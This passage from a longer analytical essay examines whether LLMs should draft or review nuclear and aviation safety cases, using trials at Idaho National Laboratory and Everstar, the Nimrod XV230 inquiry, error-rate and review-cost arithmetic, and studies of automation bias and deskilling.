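The most detailed account of AI drafting in the nuclear industry comes from Idaho National Laboratory, another American government laboratory. Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, had GPT-4o write one chapter of a preliminary documented safety analysis. The Department of Energy requires these documents for its own nuclear facilities, and they serve much the same purpose as safety cases. The facility was a test building for experimental reactors that produce up to 20 megawatts of heat, with a hypothetical reactor inside. The chapter had to describe the plant and the site and summarize the safety case.

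The team chose a standard template and a fixed set of documents, including a hazard evaluation and an analysis of possible failures. They asked safety analysts and design engineers which documents each section needed, then wrote a prompt for each section. A pre-release Microsoft program divided the work among several GPT-4o agents, which searched the documents, wrote the text and reviewed it.

Nuclear safety analysts who read the result considered it an acceptable first draft. They estimated that starting from it would take about half as long as writing the document by hand. The people who ran the program weren't nuclear safety specialists, so better prompts might have saved more time. But the report doesn't describe anyone checking the estimate by timing the corrections or writing the same chapter by hand. The template was also new, with no public example to compare the draft against.

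The analysts found many faults:

- The draft gave the reactor's output as 600 megawatts, thirty times the most the building can take.
- It described emergency core cooling and control by boric acid, which belong to other kinds of reactor.
- Some sections described what the section ought to contain instead of supplying it.
- Instructions from the prompts, first-person remarks and parts of the agents' conversations were still in the text.
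- Important numbers were missing, partly because the search software couldn't read tables and partly because the hypothetical design had no final values.

They also complained about "fluffy" language and repetition, which is worrying for anyone who hopes that AI will make safety cases shorter.

Sinha Roy and colleagues found the most dangerous mistake when they examined one section closely. The design documents limit leakage from the containment building to 5,500 cubic centimetres per second at a given test pressure, but the draft gave 10,500. A building that leaked 9,000 cubic centimetres per second would pass by the draft's figure and fail by the real one. Any reader will notice a leftover prompt, but nothing in a well-written sentence shows that its number is wrong.

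Changing the search settings also changed the draft's description of the plant. When the team let the program use passages with relevance scores as low as 20 percent, the new version included decontamination facilities and secondary control centres. Many nuclear sites have these, but it isn't clear that the ones in the draft came from the documents for this site.

The team then gave the same prompt for that section to two newer models and scored all three results from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

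| Measure | Microsoft program with GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical language | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| References to sources | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 |

Both newer models gave the correct leak rate. GPT-5.2 left out the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency, while Claude described it in detail and cited the relevant sections of the documents. This is good evidence that we can't infer much about later models from faults in GPT-4o's drafts, although it comes from one section.

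The top score may be a little generous. In the passage that Sinha Roy and colleagues quote as an example of Claude's precision, the protection system acts when two out of four channels agree, but the next sentences mention only three channels. A fourth channel may be elsewhere, or the design documents may be inconsistent. An assessor would want to know which, because two-out-of-four voting requires four channels.

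The Department of Energy has reported an even faster trial. According to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), a program from the company Everstar wrote a 208-page chapter of an NRC licence application in about a day. The department says a team would normally need four to six weeks. An expert who reviewed the chapter found it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first version.

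The comparison leaves out some of the human work. The program started from three safety analyses that experts had already written. Experts also wrote its "skill modules", which are detailed instructions for each step, including a rule to state only what the program could cite. A company could reuse the modules for later applications, but the safety analyses are specific to a site or a reactor, and someone has to produce them for each new design.

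The department's spokesperson acknowledged that the program sometimes confused a parameter's safety limit with its operating range. If the X-ray scanner normally delivers 4 to 6 units of radiation and must never deliver more than 10, its operating range is 4 to 6 and its safety limit is 10. A draft that gave 10 as the top of the operating range would leave staff with no margin for error. Both numbers are in the source documents, so checking that each number has a source wouldn't reveal the mistake. The department next wants a tool for recording and resolving discrepancies, and it intends to move experts from drafting to refinement and review.

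### Does an AI draft defeat the purpose?

Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) reject this whole approach in *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that is often critical of the AI industry. In their view, licensing exists so that people can reason about and understand a plant's safety, explore the trade-offs between designs, and explain why the plant is safe. Producing the documents faster, they argue, doesn't serve that purpose. They add that even a tiny mistake in licensing can have catastrophic, cascading consequences, and that giving commercial LLMs access to sensitive nuclear data could help states or groups that want to build weapons.

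In *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*, the AI Now Institute goes further and calls for a prohibition. Its reasons include the inaccuracy of LLMs and the operator's responsibility for controlling the plant's risks.

The argument about understanding is the best of these, and people who favour change accept its premise. Fingleton, for example, wants safety cases to show that companies understand the assets they are responsible for. Bloomfield distinguishes between engineers who produce a good case despite the struggle of writing it and those who produce one because of that struggle. Automation should remove the struggle if it is only an obstacle, but if it is how engineers come to know the plant, automation may improve the document but leave the company's people knowing less.

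Guerra and Khlaaf go too far in calling it "impossible" for AI drafting to meet the aims of licensing. An engineer who has to find out why the draft says 10,500 will learn something about the containment building, but formatting references and copying descriptions between documents probably teaches very little. It matters which parts of the work the machine takes over, and a general ban treats them all the same. Bloomfield suggests automating document production separately from the work of understanding, although he also warns that asking an LLM for objections can displace thinking.

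Guerra and Khlaaf's point about small mistakes applies to people too, as the 29 faults in the European aviation case suggest. They also describe how nuclear engineers design plants with several independent barriers, so that one failure doesn't normally cause a disaster. But a mistake in the safety case can be worse than a broken part if it leads people to misjudge several barriers at once.

The concern about sensitive data would remain even if the drafts were perfect. Idaho used a government cloud for its trial, and the Everstar trial used open documents. The Department of Energy would need a more secure system before using the approved safety analyses of real facilities.

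### What the regulators are doing

Nuclear regulators have not followed the call for a ban. In June 2026, an NRC official said that AI was already shortening the agency's licence reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). In one set of slides, the NRC lists generative AI as a way to write first drafts and to help review applications to renew a licence or raise a plant's power output.

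Another NRC presentation contains a prompt for sorting the sections of an application into three groups, so that staff can decide how closely to review each one. The model has to explain its choices using the agency's criteria. The presentation also says staff are testing prompts on current applications. Sorting sections this way could save a lot of time, but it carries more risk than drafting. If the model puts a section in the wrong group, a specialist may never read it closely, so an agency could end up checking content less closely without ever deciding to let AI approve anything.

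In May 2026, Britain's ONR published the findings of a trial project on AI in which more than 20 people from ten organisations worked through four examples from the industry. ONR says the findings are not a formal regulatory position. In Innovation News Network's *Exploring AI in nuclear regulation*, the regulator encourages trials and pilot schemes before companies adopt AI as established practice. In these statements, neither regulator proposes letting a machine accept a safety case.

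### Newer models and the comparison with mathematics

Supporters of automation are right that most of the research used models that are now out of date. Newer models have replaced even the two that did better in the comparison in Idaho's chapter.

AI has solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI announced that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The models found the proof on 18 October, and a version in the proof-checking language Lean followed the next day. If a model can construct an argument like that, it seems reasonable to expect that it can also handle a safety argument about an interlock and a timer.

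The result should raise expectations of LLMs. A long proof fails if any step is wrong, so a model that can write one can keep a complicated argument consistent, which GPT-4 often couldn't. Such models probably duplicate labels and miss unsupported goals less often than the models in Yu and colleagues' study.

Mathematicians can use Lean, a proof checker, to settle whether a proof is valid. It checks every step against fixed rules, regardless of whether a person or a machine wrote the proof. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same thing as the conjecture, but that is a much smaller job than checking the whole proof.

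Software can do something similar for the logic of a safety case. Greenwell and colleagues left purely logical fallacies out of their list because engineers can write a deductive argument in formal terms and have a machine verify it. A solver can confirm that the X-ray dose stays within its limit if the tube and the interlock work as specified, but it can't determine whether they do so in a particular airport. To find that out, someone or something has to examine the machine there and how people use it.

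Some premises are impossible to confirm. The Swiss waste case includes the claim that a layer of clay will meet the safety requirements for at least ten million years. One of its assumptions is that people who disturb the site in the future will have roughly today's technology. Neither a checker nor an expert can confirm this, so people can only judge whether it is reasonable to rely on it.

A checker also helps a model to find proofs, because the model can make thousands of attempts and throw away those that fail. The nearest equivalent for a safety case is what happens to the system afterwards, which takes years to become clear. Even then, a system with a badly flawed safety case may run for decades without an accident. In the SAFARI test of hazard ratings, even GPT-5.5 disagreed with the engineers more often than not, which suggests that progress in mathematics doesn't automatically carry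 over to safety cases.

Human assessors have no such checker either, as a supporter of automation could point out, so the comparison with mathematics can't show that people are better. But the lack of a checker means that a model's record in mathematics is evidence about its reasoning, not about its knowledge of the plant.

Organisations with the most sensitive documents may also keep using older models for some time after better ones appear. In February 2026, for example, Idaho's government cloud had approval only for GPT-4 series models, although its researchers could try newer ones outside it.

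### Less human work, or none?

Full automation has few if any open defenders. The Department of Energy wants AI to write drafts and experts to correct them. The Nuclear Institute, a British professional body, plans an operating model with proportionally fewer people, along with guidance on using generative AI to support safety cases. Dave comes closest to full automation, proposing that agents settle most questions between a regulator and an applicant, but not the potentially blocking issues.

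The debate matters because a company can keep a human signature on every safety case while steadily reducing the number of pages anyone reads. People who argue for less human work rarely say how much checking should remain, or which parts of a case a person should always examine.

Bloomfield partly answers this for tools that build arguments from reusable theories. He wants reviewers to concentrate on whether they understand each theory and whether it applies to the system, and he calls the rest "knitting". For the X-ray scanner, a reviewer would spend the day on the rule that the list of causes must be complete, and on whether anyone had good grounds for saying the list is complete, instead of tracing the links between boxes.

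He also expects the burden of proof to shift. In 2025 he told a conference of safety engineers that they have to justify using AI for now, but that in the future they will have to justify not using it. He gives no date. The change could come quite soon for some tasks, since an assessor could already ask why a team hadn't spent a few minutes getting a model's objections to its argument. A team could have to answer that question long before anyone let it work without an assessor.

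## What does a mistake in a safety case cost, and who answers for it?

Whether a team can do without an assessor depends largely on how much harm an undetected mistake would do. The best-documented example of such harm is the safety case for the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force. People wrote and approved that safety case, and its mistakes contributed to 14 deaths.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

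On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 was on a mission over Afghanistan and had just refuelled in mid-air. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, described what happened next in a speech to the oil and gas industry, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013). Within 90 seconds of finishing refuelling, the crew received a fire warning from the bomb bay and a smoke warning from another compartment. The aircraft soon lost cabin pressure, and the camera operator saw flames behind the engines on one side. The pilots turned towards Kandahar, but six minutes after the first fire warning the aircraft exploded at about 3,000 feet, killing all 14 people on board. They could not have put the fire out, because they couldn't reach the burning part of the fuselage and it had no automatic extinguishers.

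Fuel had leaked onto a pipe at about 400 degrees. The manufacturers had created the danger in stages. They fitted the hot pipe around 1969, added to the hot-air system around 1979, and installed permanent mid-air refuelling equipment, the most likely source of the fuel, around 1989.

The safety case should have caught this. British military regulations had required one for every aircraft since September 2002, and three organisations worked on the Nimrod's. The table draws on the executive summary of Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009), reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

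| Organisation | Its job | What Haddon-Cave found |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems, the manufacturer | Wrote the first two phases | Left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified", and deliberately didn't tell its customer how many |
| The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team | Managed the work, accepted it and wrote the third phase | Didn't read BAE's reports carefully, and rated the fire hazard "Tolerable" |
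| QinetiQ, a defence technology company | Independent adviser | Approved BAE's work without reading any of the reports |

The fire hazard was number H73 on the list. BAE had left it both open and unclassified, so the two percentages overlap. The project team gave H73 the wrong rating when it later had to decide what to do about the unfinished hazards.

Haddon-Cave blamed much of this on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed that had little reason to see an open hazard as more than unfinished paperwork. But 30 good years are weaker evidence than they seem, because a fleet with a one-in-forty chance of a catastrophic fire each year still has a 47 percent chance of getting through 30 years without one. There was also a warning in November 2004, while the safety case was in progress, when a hot-air duct burst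 on another Nimrod.

The document looked careful from the outside. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave recalls that the manufacturers took four years over it and charged several hundred thousand pounds. But nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base helped write it, and few of them knew it existed. The customer signed it off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

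### What the Nimrod says about people and machines

Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases in general were long and repetitive, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Consultants often wrote them in back offices without ever having seen the aircraft. Someone who distrusts AI drafts could recognise most of these faults. An LLM that works only from a project's files also lacks first-hand knowledge of the system, and it can produce the same kind of document in an afternoon.

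Yet the Nimrod case is poor evidence for relying on human judgement. Engineers and managers in three organisations had a chance to stop the safety case, and none did. A very simple program could have listed every hazard still marked "Open" before the handover meeting, including H73. Haddon-Cave concluded that proper care would have prevented the loss. He was judging with hindsight, but his conclusion is plausible because the hazard was already on record.

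Deciding whether hazard H73 was tolerable required someone who understood how fuel could reach the hot pipe. A program that listed the open hazards couldn't have made that decision. The aircraft had a history of fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, and it would have been worth asking the people who maintained it.

Audits can fail in the same way. Haddon-Cave quotes a railway safety consultant who told the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Software that confirms that every claim in an AI draft has a source also follows a paper trail. It may do so more thoroughly than a bored auditor, but it won't find a leak that nobody recorded.

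### When an error in the argument does harm

The hot pipe was in the aircraft for more than 30 years before anyone wrote the safety case. The pipe's position was an error in the system, and rating its risk "Tolerable" added an error in the argument. Although the rating didn't start the fire, it gave the project team a reason to leave the pipe alone. An "Intolerable" rating would have corrected the argument, but the crew would have been no safer unless the team also changed the aircraft.

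An argument can also be wrong about a safe system. GPT-4o's draft for Idaho National Laboratory nearly doubled the permitted leakage from the containment building. If the building leaks far less than the real limit, the mistake hurts nobody and could stay in the document for years. It becomes dangerous if the leakage later rises above the real limit and the operator, relying on the safety case, decides that no repair is necessary.

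An error causes physical harm only if it leaves a real hazard untreated. A draft that misses one hazard is much worse than one with ten duplicate labels. To judge how severe an error is, someone has to work out which decision depends on it and who would get hurt if that decision were wrong.

Hazards missing from a safety case are especially hard to count. The Ministry of Defence's procedure requires a safety case to document evidence that all "identified risks" are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. A team that had overlooked a fatal hazard in an aircraft could still honestly make that claim.

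### How small error rates add up

Even a low error rate becomes a problem in a long argument. The safety case that Odu and colleagues wrote by hand for Baidu Apollo has 38 elements. Suppose a model writes one of the same size, every element has to be right, and an error in one element makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. If a is the chance that any one element is right, the chance that all 38 are right is a multiplied by itself 38 times:

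P = a³⁸

| Accuracy per element | Average number of wrong elements | Chance that all 38 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.8 | 2% |
| 98% | 0.76 | 46% |
| 99% | 0.38 | 68% |
| 99.9% | 0.04 | 96% |

Even with 98 percent accuracy per element, more than half of the safety cases would contain at least one error. Real safety cases can be far longer. With 1,000 elements, even 99.9 percent accuracy gives only a 37 percent chance that every element is right.

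These figures partly overstate the problem, because many elements aren't critical. The Baidu Apollo case has 12 elements besides its goals, strategies and solutions, and some of those could be slightly wrong without affecting any decision. If only 8 of the 38 elements are critical, 98 percent accuracy gives an 85 percent chance that all 8 are right.

Separate lines of argument can also back each other up. Suppose two independent sets of evidence support the claim that the X-ray scanner's interlock works, and each has a 90 percent chance of being sound. The chance that at least one is sound is 99 percent. But if both rely on the same specification, and there is a 5 percent chance that a mistake in it makes both unsound, the figure falls to about 95 percent, even though each set still has a 90 percent chance of being sound.

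Errors in a real safety case are also likely to come in groups. If a model is wrong about how a vehicle brakes, it may get six related elements wrong at once. For the same average accuracy, grouped errors leave more safety cases completely right but make the flawed ones worse. A company that checked a small sample might find no errors and conclude that it could stop checking.

In another respect the calculation is too optimistic. It covers only the elements in the safety case, so all 38 could be right even if the case omits a hazard.

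The same arithmetic applies to human authors, and nobody knows their accuracy per element either. Before refining the Baidu Apollo case, two team members rated it against nine quality criteria, and both gave it close to the best possible average. Their ratings of the individual criteria agreed only moderately, with a Kendall's tau of 0.44. If two experienced reviewers disagree about how clear or complete an argument is, it will be hard to show that a person or a model gets 98 percent of the elements right.

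### When another review is worth the money

A company deciding whether to use a system can mistakenly accept an unsafe one or hold back a safe one. Suppose that accepting an unsafe system would cost £500 million on average, counting deaths, damage and the chance that no accident happens, and that delaying a safe one would cost £5 million. These numbers are invented, but the second is of the same order as the £8.5 million cost of the delay at Winfrith.

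If p is the chance that the system is unsafe, accepting the system costs p × £500 million on average, and waiting costs (1 − p) × £5 million. These costs are equal when p is about 1 percent. If p is higher, the company should wait and investigate. If an accident would cost only £20 million, the threshold rises to 20 percent, so the same doubt could justify stopping a reactor but not a warehouse robot.

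The same approach gives a price for human review. An extra review is worth having if

p × d × H > R + (1 − p) × f × D

where d is the share of fatal flaws that the review catches, H is the harm from accepting an unsafe system, R is the reviewer's fee, f is the share of safe systems that the review wrongly holds up, and D is the cost of each delay. Suppose the fee is £100,000 and the reviewer wrongly holds up one safe system in ten.

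| | Chance of a fatal flaw beforehand | Share of flaws caught | Average harm prevented | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First review | 0.5% | 40% | £1 million | £0.6 million |
| Second review, by someone with the same background | 0.3% | 10% | £0.15 million | £0.6 million |

The first review is worth the money, but the second isn't, because the first has already removed some of the risk and the second reviewer would mostly notice the same things. If the second reviewer were a maintenance technician who caught 50 percent of the remaining flaws, the review would prevent about £0.75 million of harm and be worthwhile. So the choice of second reviewer matters more than the number of reviews.

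False alarms account for about £0.5 million of the £0.6 million cost in this example. A free LLM reviewer that raised as many false alarms would save only the fee. A company could reduce the delays by having an engineer dismiss the weak objections quickly, but then it would be paying for human review again.

The Nimrod loss shows why d matters most. If each death is counted as £2 million, purely for illustration, the 14 deaths cost £28 million, not counting the aircraft. Spending another £100,000 on review would have been justified if it had at least a 1-in-280 chance of preventing the loss. But QinetiQ approved reports that it hadn't read, so its d was close to zero, and more review of that kind would have been worthless.

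The design of the argument also affects d. In *DesCert*, Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) call an assurance case efficient if a sceptical reviewer can easily find its flaws by examining individual steps. This test is useful for AI drafts, because a model could make each hour of human review more valuable by writing shorter arguments with precise claims, or less valuable by padding them.

Too much caution can also do harm. The Nuclear Institute's *Appropriate conservatism in safety cases* describes over-conservatism as relatively common, with symptoms that include excessive production costs and a safety case that its own owner doesn't find credible. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for Bloomfield and Rushby's framework, warns that excessive conservatism can even lead to "the rejection of good systems". If the rejected system is a better drug pump or a safer train signal, people may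 die because it wasn't used, and no inquiry will investigate their deaths.

Nobody knows p or d precisely for a real system, so the formula is better for comparing options than for making the final decision. It also leaves out who bears the losses. The company pays for the review and the delay, but the crew or the neighbours suffer most of the harm from an accident, so a company that counts only its own costs will buy too little review. British law partly corrects for this. Employers must protect their staff and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable", and ONR expects nuclear companies to use the safety case to show that they have done so.

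Some standards already match the amount of checking to the possible harm. Shankar and colleagues give the example of DO-178C, the civil aviation software standard. Developers must meet its roughly 71 objectives fully or in part, depending on how severe the hazard is, from minor to catastrophic.

### Who is responsible for the case

In Britain, the company that holds the licence for a nuclear site must produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. Inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judge these cases with the help of its June 2026 guide, *Safety cases*. A company may give one of its engineers the title "safety case owner", but the legal responsibility stays with the company.

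Contractors can do much of the writing, but ONR expects the company to understand the standards, assumptions and limits in their work, and to have the technical ability to act on it. It also expects the people who will use the safety case to help prepare it. ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* adds that the company must be able to demonstrate sufficient knowledge of the plant's design and safety case. A company whose staff couldn't explain an AI-written argument would struggle to meet these expectations, even if the argument was right.

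The June guide also says that a safety case should be open about where and how the company used AI, including to draft text, compile arguments or carry out safety analysis. The company should apply "appropriate oversight" to make sure the material is suitable and safety is assured. ONR doesn't say how much oversight is appropriate or how many pages a person has to read.

A British nuclear company may let an LLM draft a safety case, but the LLM can't own it. ONR gives "competent persons" inside the company the authority to prepare and maintain the case, and the company carries the legal duty.

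It is less clear whether an AI system could be the independent checker. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets international nuclear safety standards, requires independent verification of safety assessments. ONR repeats this in its guide but doesn't specify that the verifier must be human. The guide's paragraph on AI covers material that AI generates and doesn't mention AI as a verifier. A company that used an AI verifier would still have to persuade an inspector that its oversight was appropriate, and the inspector would form their own view of the case. The guide also advises inspectors in only one industry in one country, so it doesn't settle the question for cars or aircraft.

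After the Nimrod crash, the Ministry of Defence accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, according to his statement *Nimrod Review* (2009). Its rule changes included a new structure of duty holders and an independent airworthiness authority. Haddon-Cave also wanted the ministry to stop outsourcing safety cases and to give front-line operators and maintainers a major role in writing them. He proposed renaming them "Risk Cases" because they are supposed to help people manage risk, not assume safety.

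His findings about QinetiQ are relevant to any plan for an AI assessor. QinetiQ was a separate company with the title of independent adviser, which might have satisfied a rule that required only organisational separation. But its staff hadn't read the reports and asked no intelligent questions at key meetings. An LLM would at least process every page, but its independence would still be doubtful if the modeller chose the model, wrote its instructions and decided which documents it received.

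### What happens after an accident

In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), issued the day after the review came out, BAE Systems apologised and accepted "full responsibility" for failings in how it had applied its internal procedures. This is narrower than accepting responsibility for the deaths. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD responds to publication of Nimrod review* (2009) records the Defence Secretary's apology on behalf of the ministry and the RAF. Haddon-Cave also criticised ten people individually: three at BAE, three in the project team, two at QinetiQ, and two senior figures who had presided over years of cuts and reorganisation.

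An inquiry couldn't usefully criticise an LLM in this way, because an LLM has no career to lose and can't give a family an apology that would matter to them. The company that used it and the people who signed the safety case would be responsible. A good reason to keep a named person in charge of every safety case is that someone who may have to answer for a decision has a motive to read the document first.

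Being answerable for a safety case doesn't always give people a strong enough motive to check it carefully. Everyone who approved the Nimrod's flawed safety case was answerable for it. In his 2013 speech, Haddon-Cave described a "dilution of responsibility" in which it was hard to tell who was accountable for what. Each organisation could assume that another had done the careful work. An AI supplier would add another party, and its contract may well require the customer to check the output.

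Haddon-Cave advised organisations that have to outsource not to outsource their thinking. AI could make that easier or harder. An operator that used to pay consultants for its safety cases could have its own engineers write them with an LLM, and bring in the technicians who know where the fuel leaks. It could also pay for 500 generated pages and give one engineer an afternoon to sign them. That engineer would be legally answerable for the safety case, but no more likely to notice H73 than the people at the PowerPoint session.

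## What changes when engineers review arguments instead of writing them?

An engineer who writes the safety case for an X-ray scanner has to find out what could cause an overdose, read the test reports and decide whether they cover real use. The engineer learns a lot about the scanner by doing this work. A reviewer who is given a finished draft can skip most of it and still sign the document. A company that moves its engineers from writing to reviewing may therefore end up with reviewers who know too little to review well.

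### Writing as a way to understand the system

Graydon and Lehman argue that safety cases are expensive because gathering data and thinking are difficult, and that nobody can automate the thinking. In their view, an LLM mostly saves typing, which may not be worth any risk to safety. They also expect automation to make it harder for engineers to think well, and to tempt them to cut their thinking short when they need to produce more.

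The claim that nobody can automate the thinking looks weaker now than it did in May 2025, because AI models later proved a conjecture that had been open since 1991. But part of the argument doesn't depend on how good the model is. Even if a model produces a correct explanation of why the scanner is safe, the manufacturer's staff won't have worked it out themselves, and they will have to decide what to do when an interlock fails.

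Bloomfield points out that British nuclear regulation treats a safety case as a way for a company to show that it understands its plant. He also argues that not all of the struggle of writing one produces understanding. For the X-ray scanner, trying to state exactly what G1 depends on probably produces some, while hunting through three filing systems for the latest test report probably doesn't.

Engineers may find it hard to tell in advance which struggles will be useful. Bloomfield notes that editorial problems can lead to "Eureka moments". For example, an engineer tidying the references might notice that two reports use different names for an interlock, and then discover that the factory fitted two versions of it.

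Still, a lot of drafting is clerical, and writing teaches only the person who does it. When consultants write the safety case, as they often did for the British military, they take what they learned with them when they leave. An operator that replaces such a consultant with an LLM loses little understanding, and could gain some if its own engineers work through the draft properly.

Bloomfield hypothesizes that looking for objections, with the AI taking part as a colleague, may also build understanding. When he compared the two models' objections to the reactor safety report, he saw that they rested on different assumptions about what the case covered, and refining his prompts made the results clearer. But he also found the process "somewhat addictive".

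He hasn't tested the hypothesis on other engineers. Nobody appears to have compared how well people know a system after writing, attacking, or only reading its safety case, so the argument from understanding is plausible but untested.

### Supervising a machine

Graydon and Lehman add that supervising an LLM is a different task from writing, and that we don't know how well people supervise LLMs. Research on other kinds of automation gives some reason for concern.

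The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks they can't work out how to automate. The operator also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over in an emergency requires more skill than running the process every day, yet the operator gets less practice. People are also bad at watching a process in which almost nothing happens, and Bainbridge cites research that found they can stay attentive for only about half an hour.

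Reviewing a document is easier in one respect, because the reviewer can stop and continue the next day, but the other difficulties remain. If a model gets 98 percent of the elements right, the reviewer reads about 49 correct ones for every wrong one, and may well read faster as the correct ones add up.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* describes doctors who defer to an AI even when their own judgement is more accurate. It also describes the opposite, algorithm aversion, in which doctors stop trusting the AI after seeing it make mistakes or raise too many alerts. The same engineer could show both, accepting a fluent draft without enough checking and later dismissing a good objection after reading a hundred weak ones.

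Experiments with doctors and management consultants give some idea of the size of the effect. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose with advice from ChatGPT. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice for three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3 percent on average, compared with 84.9 percent for those who received sound advice.

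If the advice on the other three cases made no difference, the doctors lost about 23 points on the cases with errors. That is a large effect for people who had recently learned to watch for such errors. But every doctor in the trial had AI advice, so the trial can't show whether they would have done better without it. The researchers also planted errors in half the cases, probably far more than a good current model would make.

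*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom used GPT-4. One business problem came with a spreadsheet that looked complete and interview notes containing details that changed the answer. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5 percent got it right, compared with 70 percent of those with GPT-4 and 60 percent of those who also received a short introduction to using it.

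The consultants with GPT-4 worked faster and produced better results on other tasks, so part of the problem was that they couldn't tell which tasks it was bad at. A current model might solve the business problem easily, but a reviewer of safety cases can expect similar trouble whenever the project files look complete and the decisive fact comes from a conversation with a technician.

### Do people and AI perform better together?

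Companies often assume that a person and an AI working together will beat either one alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by pooling 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together.

They expressed the results as Hedges' g, which allows comparisons between experiments that used different scales. Apart from a small correction for sample size,

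g = (average score of the team − average score of the better one alone) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary. If it is 10 points on some test, a g of −0.23 means the team scored 2.3 points lower than the better of the two would have alone.

| Experiments | g for the team against the better one alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks (choosing from fixed options) | −0.27 |
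| Creation tasks (producing open-ended content) | 0.19 |
| AI was better than the person | −0.54 |
| Person was better than the AI | 0.46 |

On average, the teams did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone. When the person was the stronger of the two, the teams beat both. The teams also beat both on average in creation tasks, but that difference was not statistically significant.

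Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with a study that used the same set-up for several tasks. When identifying fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. When identifying birds, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. This is probably because people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI.

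In more than 95 percent of the human-AI systems, the person made the final decision, as an assessor does. This evidence suggests that human review of safety cases should help as long as engineers judge the arguments better than the model does, but could make the result worse once the model judges them better. That risk is a serious point in favour of automation.

However, safety cases differ from these experiments in ways that favour the person. In the bird task, the person and the AI saw the same photograph, but an assessor who has visited the site knows things that the model doesn't. The comparison is also demanding, because researchers can see afterwards whether the person or the AI did better, while a company has to choose beforehand. Nobody has established whether engineers or current models are better at judging safety arguments. An average score can also hide the mistakes that matter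 most.

Writing a safety case is a creation task, while accepting or rejecting each claim in a finished draft is much closer to a decision task. A company that has AI write the case and its engineers review it therefore moves those engineers towards the type of work in which teams did worse. But the result for creation tasks rests on only 34 effect sizes (separate measurements of the difference), which is weak evidence for reorganising a safety department.

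Most of the AI systems in that analysis weren't generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated it for generative AI, using 420 papers published by October 2026. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 54 of the experiments allowed a comparison with the AI alone, and in those the teams did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35). Excluding eight outlying experiments shrinks this to −0.20, so the loss is fairly robust, but its size depends heavily on those eight.

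Teams tended to do better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. That suggests dividing a safety case by type of work instead of having an engineer review all of the model's work. Vaccaro and colleagues call this result exploratory. They examined many factors without correcting for multiple comparisons, and the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

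*AutoAnalysis* is itself an example of people reviewing a machine's work. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. They call this a sanity check and say larger, independent audits are necessary. If the agents had made a serious mistake in one paper in twenty, a sample of 30 would have had about a one in five chance of missing all of those mistakes.

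### Do people lose the skill to check?

An engineer who reviews safety arguments but no longer writes them may slowly lose the ability to notice what is wrong with them. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* defines deskilling as the loss of existing abilities caused by less independent practice. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and an AI can highlight possible growths.

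In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 after.

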